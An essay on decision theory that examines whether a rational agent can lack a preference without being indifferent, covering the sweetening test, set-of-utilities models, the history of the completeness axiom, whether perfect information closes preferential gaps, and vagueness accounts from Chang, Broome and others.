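# Preferential gaps: whether a rational agent can lack a preference without being indifferent

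## What a preferential gap is and how it differs from a tie

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that selects among options, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a machine. In the standard models, an agent ranks its options, so for any two it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Someone weighing a career as an accountant against a career as a clown may have such a gap. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational agent can have preferential gaps, and whether any would remain if the agent knew everything about the options.

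Part of the dispute is about the word "preference" itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the notion and its analysis vary between disciplines. On a behavioural definition, a preference is a pattern of actual or hypothetical choices. On a mental definition, it is a state of mind, such as a comparative evaluation, that may cause or explain choices. Both definitions use the same formal vocabulary.

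### Two questions, four answers

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y. For any pair, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can each hold or fail, which gives four possible cases.

| Relation | Symbol | X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for X | X ≻ Y | yes | no |
| Strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X | no | yes |
| Indifference, or a tie | X ~ Y | yes | yes |
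| Preferential gap | X ∥ Y | no | no |

"Prefers" without qualification means strict preference. Completeness requires that at least one of the answers be yes for every pair, so it rules out only the bottom row of the table.

Some sources, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, start with strict preference and indifference and define weak preference as holding when either of them does. A gap is still a pair for which the agent has no strict preference in either direction and is not indifferent. Notation also varies. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, confusingly uses ∥ for pairs that the agent can compare and a different sign for gaps.

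A preferential gap is a fact about an agent, whereas philosophers of value use "incomparability" to mean that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Either can occur without the other. A person might prefer one of two incomparable careers as a matter of taste, and a patient might have a gap between two treatments because she has never ranked them, even though one is better for her. The literature does not keep the terms separate. Lederman writes "incomparable" where only the agent's preferences are at issue, while the encyclopedia glosses ≽ as "at least as good as", which sounds like a claim about value.

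### Why having to choose does not prove completeness

Completeness can seem obvious when we infer preferences from choices. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between X and Y. On this reasoning, it prefers X if it reliably takes X, prefers Y if it reliably takes Y, and is indifferent if it sometimes takes each or tosses a coin. These cases seem to cover every pattern of choice, which leaves no room for a preferential gap.

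Wavering between X and Y is some evidence that an agent has no strict preference, but it doesn't show that the agent is indifferent, because the agent could have a gap instead of a tie. An agent with a gap will also pick something when it has to, perhaps arbitrarily, and its picks may look just like those of an agent with a tie. So a record of choices between X and Y, however long, does not tell us whether the agent has a gap or a tie.

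Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers whether the distinction between gaps and ties matters in practice. In his example of a gap, an agent cannot compare an apple with an orange. If we take an agent with complete and otherwise impeccable preferences and replace every indifference with a gap, the new preferences violate completeness. But Gustafsson points out that they are equivalent to the old ones in practice, so completeness has no practical substance unless gaps differ from ties in some further way. The further difference he adopts appears only when one of the options gets slightly worse or slightly better.

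### The sweetening test

An example from the recent debate shows how an agent behaves when it has a tie rather than a gap. Pot C holds ten one-dollar bills, pot D holds ten other one-dollar bills, and the agent prefers neither pot. Adding a dollar to C makes the agent prefer the improved pot, C+, to D. Removing a dollar from C instead makes it prefer D to the reduced pot, C−. The same holds for changes to D. Any change the agent cares about, however small, breaks the tie.

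Now suppose option A is a jewelled Fabergé egg, option B is the agent's long-lost wedding album, and the agent again prefers neither. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar, A+, to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between A+ and the album. If so, the agent was not indifferent between the egg and the album, because the extra dollar would then have made it prefer A+ to the album.

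A small improvement of this kind is called a sweetening, and a small worsening is called a souring. Philosophers call the argument built on this test the small-improvement argument. It rests on a short derivation. Suppose that A ~ B, A+ ≻ A, and weak preference is transitive, meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

1. From A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B.
2. Suppose that B ≽ A+ as well. Since A ≽ B, transitivity would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So it is not the case that B ≽ A+.
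3. Together these amount to A+ ≻ B.

So if two options are tied, sweetening one always makes the agent prefer it to the other. This gives a test for a gap. If the agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, and prefers A+ to A but not to B, then A and B are not tied, and a gap is the only possibility left in the table. Lederman relies on the corresponding principle for sourings: if a ~ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c.

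Both steps assume transitivity, and without it the test can classify a tie as a gap. In a variant of a case in Gustafsson, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Suppose she is indifferent wherever she tastes no difference. Let A be the cup with one lump, B the cup with two and A+ the cup with three. She is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, but she prefers A+ to A. Because she does not also prefer A+ to B, the test classifies A and B as a gap, even though they are tied. The test fails here because her indifference is not transitive.

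How damaging this is depends on whether she ought to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her side by side. Gustafsson, answering a related objection, observes that she can tell the cups with one and two lumps apart indirectly, because only the first tastes different from the cup with three. If that gives her a reason to rank the cups, the case does little damage. But anyone who thinks her indifference is reasonable will want to know that the sweetening was large enough to notice before accepting that there is a gap.

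The test also cannot show that a pair is a tie. If the extra dollar produces a preference, the original pair may still have had a gap narrower than a dollar. Gustafsson allows that a gap could be so narrow that every souring produces a preference, and he proposes, as a stipulation, to count such a pair as a tie.

### Why one utility function is not enough

A utility function u assigns a number to every option. It represents an agent's preferences when the agent prefers X to Y in exactly those cases where u(X) is greater than u(Y). No utility function can represent the agent's preferences among the egg (A), the egg with the dollar (A+) and the album (B). The agent prefers neither the egg nor the album to the other, so neither number can be larger, and u(A) must equal u(B). For the same reason, u(A+) must equal u(B). Then u(A+) equals u(A), but the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+)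 to be greater.

The game theorist Robert Aumann's founding paper on the subject, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), requires less of a utility function. The function must give X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number need not indicate a preference. Many functions meet this requirement. One might give the egg 10, the egg with the dollar 10.01 and the album 6, while another might give them 4, 4.01 and 9. Both give the egg with the dollar a higher number than the egg alone, which matches the agent's one preference, but each also suggests a ranking of egg and album that the agent does not have.

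The set-of-utilities model keeps both utility functions. The two functions can represent different ways of weighing the same things, one giving more weight to market value and the other to what matters to the family.

| Option | Market weighing | Family weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 4 |
| Egg and a dollar | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Album | 6 | 9 |

The agent prefers one option to another when that option has the higher number on every weighing in the set, and it is indifferent when the two numbers are equal on every weighing. Otherwise, it has a preferential gap. The egg with the dollar ranks higher than the plain egg on both weighings, so the agent prefers it. The egg ranks higher than the album on the market weighing but lower on the family weighing, so there is a gap. The weighings would still disagree if a cent's worth of utility were added to either item.

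The width of a gap can be calculated in this model. If every dollar adds 0.01, the agent prefers the egg once it comes with more than $500, because it then overtakes the album on the family weighing. The agent prefers the album once the egg comes with a bill for more than $400, because the egg then falls behind on the market weighing. Between those figures the agent has no preference. For the two pots of ten dollars, the corresponding range is a single point. An agent with a gap can therefore still have firm preferences when the differences are large. Lederman remarks that people who think incomplete preferences are rational generally expect a big enough improvement to produce a preference.

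The mathematics does not determine what the set represents. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, a review of formal methods for aiding decisions, describe two uses. In one, the analyst combines several points of view and accepts only the rankings on which they agree. The resulting gaps belong to the preferences themselves and would remain however much the analyst learned about the person. In the other, the analyst assumes that the person has a definite ranking, knows only part of it, and collects every ranking consistent with what the person has disclosed. The gap is then in the analyst's knowledge. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest an intermediate use, in which a set of utilities can express an agent's lack of confidence in its own tastes, perhaps because it has not had time to think them through.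 The distinction matters because the same table of numbers would fit both someone who hesitates between two ice creams because she has tasted neither and someone who has tasted both and still has no ranking.

### Completeness as an axiom, and the early doubts

Completeness has its central place in decision theory because expected utility theory depends on it. The theory deals with lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the theory holds that an agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. In Gustafsson's presentation four axioms yield this result:

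- completeness;
- transitivity;
- independence, roughly the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them;
- continuity, roughly the condition that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still outweighs everything else.

Maximising expected utility also requires complete preferences. Expected utilities are single numbers, and any two numbers can be ordered, so an agent with even one gap is not an expected-utility maximiser in this sense. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the main alternative foundation, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. It also assumes that the agent can compare any two acts, as Cailloux and Destercke point out.

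The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its axiomatic form in 1944, but their method of measuring utility can fail when an agent has a preferential gap. Suppose an agent prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. The method finds the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between cocoa and a lottery that gives tea with probability α and coffee otherwise. If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, then cocoa has utility α. This assumes that such a probability exists. An agent with a gap may prefer cocoa when the chance of tea is 25 per cent, prefer the lottery when it is 75 per cent, and not be indifferent at any probability in between.

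In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) assume that for any two utilities exactly one of three relations holds: the two are equal, the first is greater, or the second is. They conceded that one may doubt this, and that it might even be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two alternatives he prefers nor that they are equally desirable. They wrote that whether such people and organisations exist is "a question of fact" that deserves further study. In a footnote, they mention that the axiom could allow for such cases by requiring "at most one" of the relations to hold instead of "one and only one". Utility would then have several dimensions instead of one, and they set the resulting theory aside as "more complicated and less satisfactory".

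Their reason for keeping the axiom was largely tactical. Economists of the time distrusted numerical utility and worked with indifference curves, which connect the bundles of goods that a consumer ranks equally. Those curves also assume that the consumer can compare every pair of bundles, so an economist who accepted them had already accepted completeness and could not object to numerical utility for assuming it. This is a good reply to that economist, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone's preferences are or should be complete.

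In the passage that Lederman quotes, Aumann calls completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that all of them describe real people inaccurately, but he could accept the others as standards for a rational person and found it hard to accept completeness even as a standard. He then showed that much of the theory holds without it. In a short correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if one strengthens an assumption akin to continuity.

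Aumann's reasons for doubt differ in kind. Some decisions concern far-fetched situations that the person will never face, and others are too complex for intuition. In both cases, the person may simply lack experience or reasoning power that a better-placed agent would have. In his remaining example, someone is willing to make rough comparisons between cocoa and a coffee-tea lottery but unwilling to fix the break-even point more precisely. That person presumably knows how all three drinks taste, so it is harder to say what further information would help. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that agents have complete information about the physical characteristics of their situation and can carry out any calculation it requires, but they still listed completeness as a separate postulate.

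## Whether perfect information would close every gap

Aumann's example of the drinker of cocoa, coffee and tea suggests that an agent could know everything relevant to a comparison and still have a preferential gap. Perfect information would close every gap if all gaps came from inexperience or a lack of time to think, but anyone who thinks it would close them all needs an argument.

When the philosopher Elliott Thornley used his example of the egg and the album in 2023, a reader made such an argument in an online discussion. The reader said it is hard to predict how much anyone would gain from a Fabergé egg or a lost wedding album, so any estimate could be off by far more than a dollar. An extra dollar does matter, but too little for a human brain to notice. Sums of money are easier to compare, because anyone can see that $1,000,001 is more than $1,000,000, even if nobody could feel the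 difference between owning one and the other. The reader concluded that if someone with perfect information were still indifferent between the egg and the album, adding a dollar to either one would make that person prefer it. On this view, there is no real difference between a gap and a tie.

The reader is right that a dollar would tip the choice of an informed agent who was indifferent. But an informed agent without a preference might have a gap rather than be indifferent, so the argument needs a reason to think that information would turn every gap into a tie or a preference. That reason has to come from the margin of error, which fits the case of the egg and the album fairly well, since the owner hasn't seen the album for years and can only guess how it would feel to have it back.

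In reply, Thornley called it a strong claim that no agent with perfect information would have a gap. He then considered a choice between things most people know well.

### Pistachio, mint and chocolate chips

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes three ice creams: a buttery pistachio, a refreshing mint, and the same mint with chocolate chips. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint-chip, while preferring mint-chip to mint. The sweetening test checks for this pattern. Thornley adds that he would prefer the pistachio if the seller put raisins in the mint, so his own lack of preference would not survive every change. He calls such incompleteness local. He wants to build global incompleteness into artificial agents, so that their gaps would survive improvements of any size.

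The set-of-utilities model can represent his preferences with two weighings, one giving more weight to richness and the other to freshness. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Flavour | Weighing that favours richness | Weighing that favours freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 10 | 5 |
| Mint | 6 | 8 |
| Mint with chocolate chips | 7 | 9 |
| Mint with raisins | 3 | 4 |

Both weighings put mint-chip above mint, so he prefers mint-chip to mint. They disagree about pistachio and mint, which score 10 and 6 on one weighing but 5 and 8 on the other. They also disagree about pistachio and mint-chip, which score 10 and 7 on the first weighing but 5 and 9 on the second. Pistachio beats mint on both weighings only when the mint has raisins, by 10 to 3 and by 5 to 4.

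None of these numbers is a guess. We can suppose that the person has eaten all four flavours many times and knows exactly how rich and how fresh each one is. What he lacks is an exchange rate between richness and freshness. If he had one, we could write it as a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of the total weight that goes to the first column. The overall scores would then be:

- pistachio: 10λ + 5(1 − λ) = 5 + 5λ
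- mint: 6λ + 8(1 − λ) = 8 − 2λ
- mint-chip: 7λ + 9(1 − λ) = 9 − 2λ

Pistachio ties with mint when λ is 3/7, and adding chocolate chips to the mint breaks the tie, as the objector would predict. Pistachio ties with mint-chip when λ is 4/7. The person has a complete ranking at every value of λ. (The exact figures depend on how we scale the two columns, but this doesn't affect the argument.) So perfect information would close these gaps if he could learn something that picked out a value of λ.

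He might also learn something that let him rule out only the values of λ below 0.5 and above 0.7. Pistachio would then score at least 7.5 and mint at most 7, so he would prefer pistachio to mint. He would still have a gap between pistachio and mint-chip, because mint-chip leads by 8 to 7.5 at 0.5 and pistachio leads by 8.5 to 7.6 at 0.7. As long as two values of λ remain, someone could invent a flavour that ranks above an existing one at one value and below it at the other, so he would have to narrow the range to a single value to close every possible gap.

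### What ignorance can explain

Being unsure what the options are worth does not by itself produce a gap. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to an agent, and B is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80. Both options have an expected utility of 50, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent. Adding 1 to A, whatever A turns out to be worth, raises its expected utility to 51, and the agent now prefers it. Uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because A is better by 1 in every case. If the agent later learns what A is worth, it will have a strong preference, even though it was indifferent before.

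So the margin of error explains the ineffective dollar only if the agent departs from this model. The agent might, for example, have no exact probabilities. Suppose A is worth 100 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise 0, and the alternative is a sure 50. The expected utility of A is then anywhere from 40 to 60. Under a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, the agent prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on every probability in the range. The agent therefore has no preference between A and the sure 50. Adding 1 to A moves its range to between 41 and 61, which still includes 50, so by the sweetening test, the agent has a gap. The agent would prefer A only if the improvement exceeded 10.

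Information closes this gap. Once the agent learns whether A is worth 100 or 0, it has an obvious preference. Even a precise probability would be enough, since a probability of 0.55 would give A an expected utility of 55.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) studies decision makers of this kind. It assumes that they have a well-defined utility function and lack only the information to defend one probability over another, and it reports the view that silence is then more rational than pretending to know. But decision makers also have to act, so the paper adds a second, complete ranking, which compares options by their lowest expected utility on any probability in the range. In the example, the first ranking leaves a gap between A and the sure 50, while the second, with the same range of probabilities, puts the sure 50 first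 because A has a minimum of 40.

Gaps can also depend on how much is at stake. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines an urn that contains only black and white balls. A person has watched fifteen draws, with each ball put back afterwards, and nine were black. She can take a bet that pays $15 if the next ball is black and costs her $10 if it is white. The bet is favourable if more than 40 per cent of the balls are black, and she might well prefer it to not betting. A second bet multiplies both sums by 100,000, so she could win $1.5 million or lose $1 million. Hill thinks she could reasonably have no determinate preference about this larger bet, even if every dollar is worth the same to her. An expected-utility maximiser with a single probability would treat the two bets alike. In Hill's model, a person needs more confidence in her beliefs when more is at stake, and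 fifteen draws may be enough for the small bet but not for the large one. Telling her the true proportion of black balls would close the gap, though she still would not know the colour of the next ball.

Hill, and Gilboa and colleagues, set aside any uncertainty decision makers might have about their own utilities. Their models show how ignorance of the world can produce real gaps, which information would close. But they don't explain the ice cream case, because the person choosing a flavour isn't unsure of any probability.

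Random error in the agent's valuations comes closer to what the objector had in mind. Suppose the egg and the album are worth exactly the same to the agent, but each time it values either of them, it makes an independent error with a standard deviation of $10,000. The error in the difference between the two valuations then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10,000, or about $14,142. If the errors are normally distributed, the agent picks the egg half the time, and adding a dollar to the egg raises that chance to about 0.50003. It would take more than a billion choices to detect a change that small with any confidence, so the agent and everyone watching would think the dollar made no difference. Adding $10,000 would raise the chance to about 0.76.

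This agent has a tie that looks like a gap. If perfect information removed the errors, one dollar would settle the choice, as the objector said.

Random error can produce the ice cream pattern too. If someone overrates the mint on a particular day, she overrates both mint and mint-chip, so the error cancels when she compares them. She can therefore be certain that the chips are an improvement while remaining unsure how either flavour compares with pistachio. But the chocolate chips are a much bigger change than a dollar added to a Fabergé egg. To explain why they don't settle the comparison with pistachio, the objector has to say that people misjudge flavours they have eaten for years by more than an improvement they can easily taste.

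### Whether a taster can be mistaken

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that ignorance does not explain cases like this. Writing about value, she argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that two items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* she describes her strategy as an argument by elimination. One rival explanation to eliminate is that one of the three usual relations holds but we don't know which.

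Chang gives her fullest reply to that explanation in *Hard Choices* (2017). She imagines someone deciding whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to her right now. The taster tries both and judges that neither does, since one is tart and cooling and the other sweet and warm. After somebody adds whipped cream to the pie, the taster agrees that it tastes better than the plain pie, but she tries the sorbet again and still judges that neither it nor the improved pie tastes better. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang argues that ignorance cannot explain this, because the taster has first-personal authority over what tastes better to her. If she is functioning normally, her judgment settles the question, "give or take a margin of error".

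Chang anticipates that the whipped cream might fall within that margin, and says we should then add more, perhaps a second dollop and some cinnamon, until the pie definitely tastes better than it did. But someone who favours the ignorance explanation can reply that the extra cream shows only that the taster can tell the improved pie from the plain one, which is easy because they have so much in common. It doesn't show that the improvement exceeds her error in comparing pie with sorbet. We could keep adding cream until it did, but by then she might prefer the pie, as she also would if she had started with a narrow gap.

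The argument therefore rests on her authority, and I think Chang is right about this, at least for taste. If the owner of the album is wrong about how much she will enjoy having it back, her feelings next year can show it. Nothing comparable could show that someone who has just tasted sorbet and pie, and finds neither better, is wrong about how they taste to her now. A defender of the ignorance explanation might say that she would pick the sorbet slightly more often over many choices, and that this shows she prefers it. But whether a slight tendency to pick something amounts to a preference depends on how we define preference, so the tendency can't settle the matter without further argument.

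Desserts don't matter much, so Chang adds the case of a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient has the same authority over which is worse for her, and she might judge that neither is worse without judging them equally bad. For choices such as careers, where nobody has that authority, Chang appeals to practical certainty. A person on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights that she doesn't need to go back and check, but she would need to be surer that she hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang thinks we can likewise be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good.

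This extension is weaker. The person who turned off the lights probably remembers flicking the switch, but someone comparing two careers usually has little to go on except that she can't tell which is better. We would expect the same if one were better and she didn't know it. The taste cases show at most that some gaps have nothing to do with ignorance, and they don't show how many of the gaps between careers, cities or medical treatments are like that.

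### What kind of information could supply an exchange rate

"Perfect information" could include several kinds of facts, which bear differently on the missing rate between richness and freshness. Facts about the options can close gaps. If the pistachio turns out to be stale, its scores might fall from 10 and 5 to 5 and 3, and the person would then prefer the mint on both weighings. This fact closes the gap by changing the pistachio's scores, but it doesn't determine how much weight he should give richness and freshness. Even if he knows everything about the ice creams, the two weighings may still rank them differently.

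He can learn things from tasting the ice creams that he can't learn from a recipe, and someone who has never tried pistachio may lack a preference for that reason alone. Tasting both might even do more than correct the scores, because he might find that he simply likes one better. But he might also find that he likes neither better, as Chang's taster does, and another taste would only give her more of the same evidence.

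Information about his own values looks more promising, because he may already have an exchange rate that he has never noticed, like the people in Cailloux and Destercke's review whose definite rankings the analyst knows only in part. Learning the rate would close the gap. But if he has no such rate, complete knowledge of his own mind would include knowing that he has none. Boot argues in *Problems of Incommensurability* that in many cases the values at stake don't allow any determinate weights. It would also be odd to look for the rate outside his attitudes. As David Sobel observes in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, even philosophers who think that a person's good is largely independent of her attitudes should let those attitudes count when it comes to ice cream.

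That leaves unlimited reflection. Gilboa and colleagues describe an official who has to work out a policy and starts without a complete ranking. For her, they write, "Well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data." They think she should have complete preferences by the end, because otherwise she will be stuck. Reflection may well lead her to form them, but it doesn't follow that she had them all along. The outcome might also depend on where reflection starts. Someone who first thinks about hot afternoons might end up giving most weight to freshness, but the same person might end up favouring richness if she starts from memories of winter dinners. If both lines of thought are equally good, there is no single result of unlimited reflection for her to learn.

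The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet ranked two options but might do so with more information or thought, and assertive when she holds that they cannot be ranked. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, makes a general case for allowing incomplete preferences in the theory of choice. A person with a tentative gap has a reason to find out more before choosing, while a person with an assertive gap would be wasting her time. But she can be wrong about which kind she has. For example, someone who says that two careers cannot be ranked may know too little about them.

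The legal philosopher Donald Regan thinks this is what usually happens. In an essay on the work of Joseph Raz, who defended incommensurability, Regan treats the appearance of incommensurable options as a sign of our ignorance. Experience gives his view some support, since people who agonise over two jobs often do develop a preference after visiting both offices, and they rarely conclude that the visits were pointless. But this evidence supports a claim about most gaps, not all of them. It is also consistent with people forming their preferences as they investigate. And it has little force for choices about ice cream, because people finished investigating those options long ago.

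### Does "knowing your utilities" assume a single scale?

A defender of the objection might give a shorter argument. An agent with perfect information knows how much utility it would get from each option. Those amounts are numbers, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So the agent must either prefer one option or be indifferent between them.

This argument is circular because it assumes that a single utility function represents the agent, which is true only if the agent has no gaps. An agent with a gap could know every utility function in its set perfectly and still have the gap. The person choosing an ice cream would know that pistachio scores 10 and 5 and that mint scores 6 and 8, but he could look up a single utility for pistachio only if someone had already combined its two scores.

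Hedonists can avoid the circle. They hold that how well someone's life goes depends only on pleasure and pain, and we could in principle compare pleasures without asking what anyone prefers. If the pistachio would give more pleasure than the mint, an informed agent who wants only pleasure will prefer it. If the two would give exactly the same amount, the agent will be indifferent, and adding a few chocolate chips to one will make the agent prefer it. A hedonist can also explain why some improvements seem not to matter. A dollar plus one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of another dollar is better than a dollar, but so slightly that nobody would bother to act on the difference.

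Completeness requires only that we can rank any two pleasures, so hedonists don't need a unit of pleasure. Chang finds it hard to believe in a unit of gustatory pleasure, by which pie with cream could be, say, 1.43 units more pleasurable than pie without, but she also stresses that things without a common unit can still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that the term "common measure" is ambiguous, since for some philosophers it requires only a ranking.

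Her case of the week of severe pain and the year of headaches is harder to resolve. To rank them by total pain, we need to know how much extra duration makes up for a given drop in intensity. That is an exchange rate too, and nothing in the experience of either pain obviously supplies it. A hedonist may reply that each moment has a definite amount of pain and we can add these amounts up, but this again assumes that they are on a scale that permits addition. The taste cases raise a similar doubt about single moments, since richness and freshness may be two ways of being pleasant, with no further fact about which is more pleasant overall.

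Even if pleasure forms a single scale, the conclusion applies only to agents who care about nothing else. The owner of the wedding album may want it because it records her marriage, whether or not it would give her more pleasure than the egg. A hedonist can say that she ought to care only about pleasure, but that is a claim about what is worth wanting, and more information about the egg and the album would not establish it.

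### Informed selves who disagree

Some philosophers have used perfect information to define what is good for a person. Peter Railton holds, roughly, that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, explains that such accounts require someone to grasp, both intellectually and imaginatively, the ways her life might go. These accounts seem to make very different lives comparable, because we could in principle ask her informed self which one she would choose. If there is always an answer, perfect information would close the gaps between lives as well as between desserts.

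Critics doubt that one person could be informed in the required way. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), calls the approach unworkable, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs his reasoning in *Against utilitarianism*. Some things about a life may be available only to those who live it, and in that case the informed self has to experience each life. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she can't experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person would, because she already knows too much. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly, but she may judge the same life differently at different times. Someone then has to combine the conflicting judgments, and Sobel doubts there is a correct way to do it.

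Gwern, one defender, replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs, and that no account of the good could meet that standard. He also reports the defence that one can assess a life by knowing the facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Another defender accepts that the informed self's ranking would be rough, and gives comparing ice cream flavours as an everyday example of the same difficulty. The most interesting response for the question of gaps comes from a commenter on Gwern's essay, who suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should conclude that the two lives are incomparable. Disagreement among the informed selves would then be a reason to expect gaps, much as disagreement between the two weighings produces a gap between pistachio and mint.

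Rosati also worries that a person's fully informed self may lack the authority to judge what is good for that person. What is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about, and a self who has absorbed every possible life may have become too different from her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the account by counting a person's ideals about who to become among her present motives, so that her informed self would consider them.

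It is also unclear why information should have this authority. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Gwern's essay, the philosopher David Enoch compares a preference with a watch. We check that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and we would not have that reason to check it. Likewise, if an ice cream flavour is better for someone only because she prefers it, there is no independent fact that her better-informed preference would track more accurately. She may still want to know what is in the ice cream before she chooses. But if she knows that and still has no preference, it is hard to say what her informed self would have discovered that she hasn't.

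## Whether hard comparisons have an indeterminate answer instead of none

Someone who knows everything about pistachio and mint, and still can't say which he prefers, might either prefer one of them or be indifferent, with no definite answer as to which. Similarly, when a man has lost some of his hair, we may be unwilling to say either that he is bald or that he isn't, but many philosophers still hold that he is one or the other. On the vagueness explanation, "prefers" is vague in the same way as "bald", and apparent preferential gaps are borderline cases of preference.

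### Two readings of the same numbers

The set-of-utilities model fits both explanations. On the gap reading, a person has a preferential gap between two options when the weighings disagree about how to rank them. On the vagueness reading, each weighing is an admissible way of making "prefers" precise, and each gives a complete ranking. A statement about the person's preferences is then definitely true if it holds on every weighing, definitely false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate.

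In the ice cream example, suppose that every value of λ, the weight on richness, is admissible from 0 to 1. The scores then give these rankings:

| Value of λ | Pistachio or mint? | Pistachio or mint-chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | prefers mint | prefers mint-chip |
| Exactly 3/7 | tie | prefers mint-chip |
| Between 3/7 and 4/7 | prefers pistachio | prefers mint-chip |
| Exactly 4/7 | prefers pistachio | tie |
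| Above 4/7 | prefers pistachio | prefers pistachio |

It is indeterminate whether he prefers pistachio to mint, because the answer varies from row to row. But in every row he either prefers one or is indifferent, so his preferences are definitely complete.

The sweetening test reveals a gap only if he lacks the preferences in both columns, but in every row of the table he has at least one of them. So on the vagueness reading, he definitely has at least one of the two preferences, even though we can't definitely attribute either one to him. Someone who treats "he doesn't definitely prefer it" as "he doesn't prefer it" will think the test has revealed a gap.

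Espinoza (2008) makes this objection about value in *The small improvement argument*. He argues that the small-improvement argument does not establish incomparability, because it does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to the vagueness of "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". The table shows that the objection also works for preferences. The test can still show that two options are not definitely tied, but we need another reason to choose between the two readings.

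### Broome's argument from the collapsing principle

John Broome's 1997 paper *Is incommensurability vagueness?* compares Stonehenge with a chain of churches, from St Peter's in Rome down to a small gospel chapel. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and the chapel is less impressive. For churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, Broome thinks there is no determinate answer. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he calls such cases soft. In a hard case, it would be plainly false that the church is more impressive, that Stonehenge is, or that they are equally impressive.

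Broome argues that there are no hard cases. His main premise is the collapsing principle, which is meant to hold for every comparative. For example, if it is false that Y is more impressive than X, and not false that X is more impressive than Y, then X is more impressive than Y. The principle has some appeal, because there is some reason to call X more impressive and none to call Y more impressive.

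1. Suppose some churches in the middle of the chain are hard cases. Since "more impressive" is vague, the churches that are more impressive than Stonehenge don't stop at a sharp line. So just above the hard cases there is a borderline church, for which it is neither true nor false that it is more impressive than Stonehenge.
2. Stonehenge isn't more impressive than the hard cases, and the borderline church is higher in the chain than they are. So it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the borderline church.
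3. By the collapsing principle, the borderline church is more impressive than Stonehenge. But then it isn't borderline.

The argument doesn't affect the Salisbury Cathedral comparison if neither "the cathedral is more impressive" nor "the cathedral is less impressive" is false, because the principle then doesn't apply. If the principle is true, a comparison can be vague or have hard cases, but not both, and Broome thinks comparisons of value are obviously vague.

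The principle itself is doubtful. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, attacks it with an example that depends on a property whose relevance to value is indeterminate. If X has more of such a property than Y and they are otherwise alike, Y is definitely not better, but it is indeterminate whether X is. Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) report that Broome replies by questioning whether such properties exist. They also discuss an example with two suitors that seems to avoid this reply. Suppose baldness definitely counts against a suitor, and A and B differ only in that B is borderline bald. B is definitely not the better suitor, but it is indeterminate whether he is worse.

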